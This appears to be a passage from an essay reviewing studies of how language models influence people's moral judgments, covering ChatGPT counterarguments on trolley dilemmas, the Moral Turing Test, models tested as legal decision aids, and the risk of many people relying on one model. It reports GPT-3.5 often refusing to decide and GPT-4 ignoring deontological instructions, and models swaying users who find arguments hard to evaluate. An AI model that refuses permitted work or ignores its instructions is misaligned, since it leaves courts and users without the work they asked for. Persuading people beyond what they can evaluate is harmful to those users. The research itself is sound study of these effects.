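It is odd that one moral outlook would turn people against both abortion rights and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological thinking makes people avoid responsibility for a possible wrong, so they prefer to leave the law as it is. A simpler possibility is that people carried over a habit of answering "no" from the dilemmas to the policies. A consistent deontologist rejects the harmful act in all 20 dilemmas, so people in that group had just heard a long series of arguments for that answer. Wording half of the policies as proposals to keep the current law would separate the two explanations, since a preference for existing law would then produce more agreement.

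### Arguing against the user

Those chatbots pushed everyone in a group towards the same theory, but in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT argued against whatever each person had first decided. The participants were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. They judged the two familiar trolley cases, first diverting the trolley and then pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

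After reading the counterargument, 32% of people changed sides on the first dilemma and 37% on the second. On the first dilemma, older people changed their ratings more than younger people did. On the second, older people with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were more likely to move to ChatGPT's side, though nobody in the study showed signs of general intellectual impairment. People were more likely to change sides if they were less sure of their first answer or found the question harder. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots did not predict who would change sides.

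The exact rates need some caution, partly because the six-point rating scale had no midpoint, so moving from 3 to 4 counted as changing sides. Everyone read a counterargument, so the design can't show how many people would have changed their answers just from being asked again. But few people in the forum experiment by Chen and colleagues wavered without new information, which suggests that the arguments had an effect. Tamura and colleagues did not preregister their predictions, and they describe the tests as exploratory.

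Changing your mind is not harmful in itself. People who are unsure have good reason to respond to an argument, and hearing the other side is part of the reflection that would improve their views under the second standard of calibration. Counterarguments also push people in both directions, so they don't necessarily make public opinion more uniform. The finding about cognitive ability is more worrying, because some people may have accepted the argument when they found it hard to evaluate.

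In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), people judged moral answers and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They tended to prefer the models' answers, but were less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it. A label such as "written by AI" might therefore reduce a model's influence. But models still influenced people in the experiments by Lyu and Tamura and their colleagues, where participants knew or could easily tell that they were dealing with a machine.

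### Assisting a court

A court's decision binds the people it affects, unlike a chatbot's advice to its users. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim tested whether language models could serve as legal decision aids, using trolley problems and similar dilemmas. They report a marked mismatch between GPT's decisions and people's in their abstract, as quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026). They then instructed the models to decide on particular moral grounds.

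| Model | Response to the instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Followed them, but often refused to decide |
| GPT-4 | Stayed utilitarian when told to decide on deontological grounds |
| o3-mini | Followed deontological instructions, but would not balance the two theories |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Responded most among four models from other companies |
| Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo | Had a strong utilitarian leaning and responded little |

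Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's decisions. The researchers conclude that instructions cannot yet fully align a model's advice with the moral convictions of the public or of a legislator acting on the public's behalf.

Matching public opinion and following the law are different aims. A model that matches public opinion is useful only while the law does too. If a legislature changes the law, it needs a model that will follow the change, so Gemini's responsiveness may matter more than Claude's closeness to people's views. That responsiveness is also a risk, because whoever writes the instructions can change the model's verdicts without changing the law.

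o3-mini's failure to balance the theories may partly reflect the task, because an instruction that sets no exchange rate between duties and consequences gives the model nothing definite to follow. Trolley problems are also a limited test of legal work, because judges usually have statutes and earlier cases to apply and must explain how the facts fit them.

### One adviser for many people

A single model is attractive, in court or in a chat window, because it could treat similar cases alike. Two patients who need a kidney, or two defendants who did the same thing, should not get different outcomes because they met different officials. A developer who finds a mistake in the model can also correct it for everyone at once.

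The drawback of many people consulting one model is that they all get the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same moral question, which has a better and a worse answer, and each consults a different adviser who is right 70% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, about 300 people will get the worse answer, and the number will rarely be below 270 or above 330. If all 1,000 instead consult one model that is right 70% of the time, an average of 300 people per question still get the worse answer over many questions, but on any one question either all of them do or none do.

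Relying on a single model also hides how hard the question is. Two people who consulted different advisers would get conflicting answers 42% of the time, which would give them a reason to reconsider, but they would never see that disagreement if they both consulted the same consistent model. Switching to another company's model may not help much, because leading models often favor the same answer and give similar reasons.

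Current models' verdicts can change with the wording of a question, so two users with the same problem may get different answers, as they might from two officials. But a model's general leaning remains across many users. Modern chatbots also give fluent reasons, which make their verdicts harder to dismiss than Delphi's answers of a few words.

Influence of this kind would also make unwarranted certainty harder to detect. Suppose 70% of people think an act is wrong, and a popular model confidently calls it wrong whenever anyone asks. If this persuades a fifth of the other 30%, the next survey will show 76%. The model will then look better calibrated against public opinion, even though public opinion has changed and the model has not.

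Reporting the split would not leave opinion untouched either, as the forum experiment showed, but users would at least learn that other people disagree.
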